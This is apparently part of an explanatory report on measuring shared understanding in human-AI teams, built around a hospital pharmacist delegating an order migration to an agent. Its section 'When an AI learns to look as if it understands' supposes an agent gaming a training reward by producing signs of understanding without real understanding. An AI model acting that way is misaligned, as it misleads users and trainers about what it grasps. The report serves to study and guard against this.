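Rosenman, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *A Simulation‐based Approach to Measuring Team Situational Awareness in Emergency Medicine*, tested 41 three-person teams of doctors, nurses and medical students. Each team treated a simulated emergency, then its members answered questions about the situation and rated how well the team had shared an understanding of it. Average agreement on the questions was 0.61, and teams ranged from 0.19 to 0.9. Agreement correlated with how well the team treated the patient, but not with the team's own rating of its shared understanding.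 With 41 teams, a correlation below about 0.31 would not be statistically significant, so a weak link between agreement and self-rating is still possible. Evans and colleagues describe these two measures as positively correlated, but the study's abstract contradicts this.

In *Measuring situation awareness in command and control*, Salmon, Walker and colleagues gave 20 people a military planning exercise and measured their situation awareness with freeze questions, a self-rating and a method based on critical incidents. The researchers concluded that the three methods assess situation awareness in very different ways.

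Measures that look similar can differ in how well they predict performance. In the simulated city, three ways of scoring mental models agreed poorly, and Resick and colleagues found that only the networks predicted how well teams adapted and performed. Their results also suggest that one score is not enough, because the quality of the members' models mattered most for adaptation when the models differed and was unrelated to it when they were very similar. In another study, *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues found that accuracy was associated with reaching the team's goals, while similarity was associated with team viability, roughly the team's capacity to keep working together. A hospital that measured only similarity could therefore fail to notice that a pharmacist and an agent who work well together are getting orders wrong.

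There is much less evidence from teams that include an AI. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes a study that compared all-human teams with teams containing one or two agents, but in which the researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models. No study appears to have compared the main kinds of measure on the same human-AI teams. A good study would plant known misunderstandings in some of the teams, then count how many each measure detected and how often it flagged the other teams.

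Until then, low agreement between measures may mean that each detects misunderstandings the others miss, which is a reason to combine them, or that some detect very little. Roberts, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *State of Science*, recommend combining methods such as self-reports, observer ratings and automated recordings, but note that most teamwork measures were developed largely on human teams. Adding a self-rating to the decision questions probably wouldn't help the hospital much, because a hidden misunderstanding doesn't make anyone less confident.

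### When most alarms are false

Suppose the hospital delegates 100 tasks to agents, and 10 of those tasks involve a hidden misunderstanding that would cause harm. A check finds half of these misunderstandings and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 90 tasks. It therefore raises 14 alarms, of which 5 are real, and misses 5 misunderstandings.

Its precision is 5 ÷ 14, or 36%. Of the 86 tasks without an alarm, 5 still involve a misunderstanding, so the absence of an alarm lowers the risk only from 10% to 5.8%.

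The same check looks much worse when misunderstandings are rarer. These figures are for 1,000 tasks:

| Tasks with a harmful misunderstanding | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 50 | 90 | 36% | 50 |
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 99 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.5 on average | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 on average |

Nobody knows which row describes delegated work in hospitals. Differences in understanding are probably common, since people often leave meetings with some unresolved, but most do no harm.

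An experiment by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, shows how many differences a sensitive monitor can find. Twenty pairs of people had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One had written descriptions of the targets and the other had the better binoculars. A language model searched transcripts of their conversations for four kinds of discrepancy:

- The partners hold contradictory beliefs.
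- One partner lacks something that the other knows.
- A partner believes something false.
- A partner believes something that nobody can confirm or rule out.

It found 1,447 discrepancies in 80 eight-minute rounds, about one every 27 seconds. Most were of the second kind, which can reflect a sensible division of labour. A monitor that interrupted for every discrepancy would make the work impossible, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

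Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the discrepancy counts against task scores for only two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5, but a useless detector would have a 50% chance of putting two pairs in the right order.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check with 5% precision can still be worthwhile if the harm is serious enough. Whether it is depends on six quantities:

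- p, the share of tasks with a harmful misunderstanding
- r, the recall, or the share of those that the check finds
- f, the share of other tasks on which it raises a false alarm
- c, the cost of running the check once
- a, the cost of looking into an alarm
- H, the harm if nobody finds the misunderstanding

The check prevents harm in a share p × r of tasks, assuming that looking into a real alarm always solves the problem. It raises an alarm in a share p × r + (1 − p) × f. The benefit is therefore greater than the cost when:

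p × r × H > c + a × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Dividing both sides by p × r gives the smallest harm that justifies the check:

H > (c + a × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]) ÷ (p × r)

Suppose the check takes three minutes and each alarm takes ten minutes to look into. If 10% of tasks hide a misunderstanding, the check is worthwhile when the harm is equivalent to more than 88 minutes of work:

(3 + 10 × 0.14) ÷ 0.05 = 88

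At 1%, this rises to about 13 hours, and at 0.1% to about 133 hours. If a mistake only meant spending perhaps two hours restoring orders from a backup, the check would be worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%. If a missing blood thinner could lead to a patient having a stroke, the check would be worthwhile even at 0.1%.

By the same formula, at 1%, finding every misunderstanding instead of half would lower the threshold from 13.5 hours to 6.8, while halving the false alarms would lower it only to 11.8.

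However, this assumes that people take every alarm seriously. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, only 13.6% of people stopped a dangerous command. If the pharmacist looked into only that share of alarms, both real and false, the threshold at 1% would rise to about 77 hours. Most of the harm from false alarms therefore comes from people learning to ignore the real ones.

The hospital can also reduce H instead of checking more, for example by blocking permanent deletion. It would still need to check orders that a ward is using.

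### Asking changes what is measured

If a researcher questions the pharmacist and the agent on Friday and lets them discuss their answers, the two may agree by Monday. That helps the pharmacist, but it could mislead the researcher into concluding that people and agents rarely misunderstand each other.

*Team cognition in healthcare simulation* describes measuring team understanding as an educational intervention and recommends that researchers study how it affects behaviour. Lindley and colleagues observed such an effect in a scientific team that worked with AI agents. An agent asked the team structured questions, one at a time. Once, three members each gave a different answer to the same question, then discussed their answers. Members said they left these sessions with a clearer shared understanding.

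Researchers can avoid the problem by asking only after the task, as Rosenman and colleagues did, but then the answers come too late to prevent harm. They can also question only half the teams and compare their results with those of the rest. This would show how much the questions themselves help, which the hospital would also want to know.

Interruptions can also do harm. In Endsley's 2021 review, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT's freezes found any effect on performance or workload. Six of 15 studies found harm from SPAM, in which people answer questions while they work. Stopping the agent for two minutes may therefore be safer than questioning a busy pharmacist while she works.

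Questioning a copy of the agent avoids changing the working agent, but corrections made to the copy don't reach the working agent either. If the copy says it would delete the blood thinner order and the pharmacist corrects it, the working agent will still delete the order. Somebody has to give the correction to the working agent and run the test again on a new copy.

### When an AI learns to look as if it understands

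If a developer rewards an agent during training whenever users say they felt understood, the agent could earn the reward by finding out what users mean, but warm acknowledgements might work just as well and take less effort. If the developer rewarded good restatements instead, the agent could learn to describe the task perfectly and still run a command with a 30-day default.

There is little direct evidence about this. GPT-3.5's badly timed questions show that a model can produce more of a sign of shared understanding without using it well, though instructions caused that behavior, not training. Models trained to shorten names as people do may also produce the sign without using it well.

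Training on a measure can also produce a useful skill, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained a question-writing model on invented meetings and tested it on real ones. The model was rewarded only when two simulated participants, answering separately, gave different answers, so sounding perceptive wasn't enough. But it only wrote questions and didn't have to carry out anyone's instructions. A better test would train an AI partner to score well on one measure of shared understanding, then check whether it also improved on another measure not used in training. No published study seems to have done this.

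The hospital can protect itself by keeping its test cases away from whoever trains the agent and changing them regularly. It should also score what the agent's command does to the orders, not only what the agent writes.

### When to measure again

The pharmacist and the agent might agree completely on Friday and disagree by Sunday, even if nobody has edited the instructions. Suppose the instructions are to archive orders that have been "inactive" for 90 days. On Saturday, a ward starts marking orders as inactive when it pauses them before surgery, so "inactive" now covers orders that the ward is about to need.

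Lindley and colleagues call the ability to keep working compatibly as things change "coordination continuity". They describe a cycle of four stages, which can overlap:

1. **Build:** the partners establish enough shared understanding to act.
2. **Act:** they do some of the work, which may change the situation.
3. **Drift:** their interpretations move apart, or the situation changes and a document no longer fits it.
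4. **Rebuild:** they restore enough shared understanding for the next step.

Drift was observed in a machine-learning research team that planned its work in two-week periods and met weekly. Members believed they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted priorities, success criteria or next steps slightly differently, and they often didn't notice the differences until the next meeting. AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

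Keeping more records didn't solve the problem. Lindley and colleagues' own project had 186 meeting transcripts that its agents could consult, but there were so many that it was hard to tell what an agent was taking into account.

They recommend paying special attention to "consequential moments", when somebody is about to act on a document or plan that may no longer apply, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Possible signs include an action that is hard to reverse, a transfer of responsibility and a commitment to one interpretation. Handing over work or returning to it after a break is a particularly clear case.

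In the formula, p and H are both high at these moments, so a check is most likely to be worthwhile then. But the framework is based on the researchers' own experience and two small studies of teams, and nobody has tested whether checks at these moments prevent more harm than checks at other times.

Nobody has doubts during a hidden misunderstanding, so the hospital can't wait for someone to feel uncertain about a plan. It needs triggers that software can recognise, such as a command that permanently deletes records, a change of shift, a readmission or an update to the agent's model.

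Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that a pair's average number of discrepancies in the first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with its number in the fourth. They caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. Even so, if the pattern also appeared in human-AI teams, the hospital could use it to decide which pairs of people and agents to check more often.

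### A sequence for the hospital

The cheapest arrangement would be to ask decision questions only when an automatic signal raised an alarm. With the figures above, the hospital would question the partners on 14 tasks out of 100, but it would still miss the 5 misunderstandings that the signal had missed. It should therefore use cheap signals throughout the work and ask decision questions before every irreversible step, whether or not there has been an alarm. For the migration, this could work as follows:

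1. **When the pharmacist gives the instruction:** Software notes that the job can delete records and that "stale" has no definition. It withholds permission to delete, but lets the agent read the records and draft a command.
2. **Before she goes home:** She and a copy of the agent separately answer three decision questions, including one about a ward patient with an old order. A colleague also runs the draft command on test data. If anything differs, she corrects the working agent, and the colleague repeats the test with a new case.
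3. **During the weekend:** The agent archives orders in small batches. Before each batch, the software checks the current patient list and pauses the job if an order belongs to anyone in the hospital. It also pauses if the number of orders is far from what she expected. These checks take almost none of her time.
4. **When someone else takes over:** The pharmacist on call answers the decision questions too. Otherwise, the hospital would be relying on Friday's agreement with a person who is no longer in charge.
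5. **Before any permanent deletion:** The responsible pharmacist and a new copy of the agent answer questions about cases that have come up since Friday, such as the man readmitted on Saturday. The agent waits until somebody has compared the answers.
6. **After the migration:** Staff record every alarm, whether it was real, and every order that a nurse had to enter again.

These records will show how often the checks raise false alarms, but not how many misunderstandings they miss, because some are never discovered. The hospital can estimate the share missed by giving 20 copies of the agent a wrong definition of "stale" and counting how many the checks catch. If they catch 11, the estimated recall is 55%, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be between 34% and 74%.
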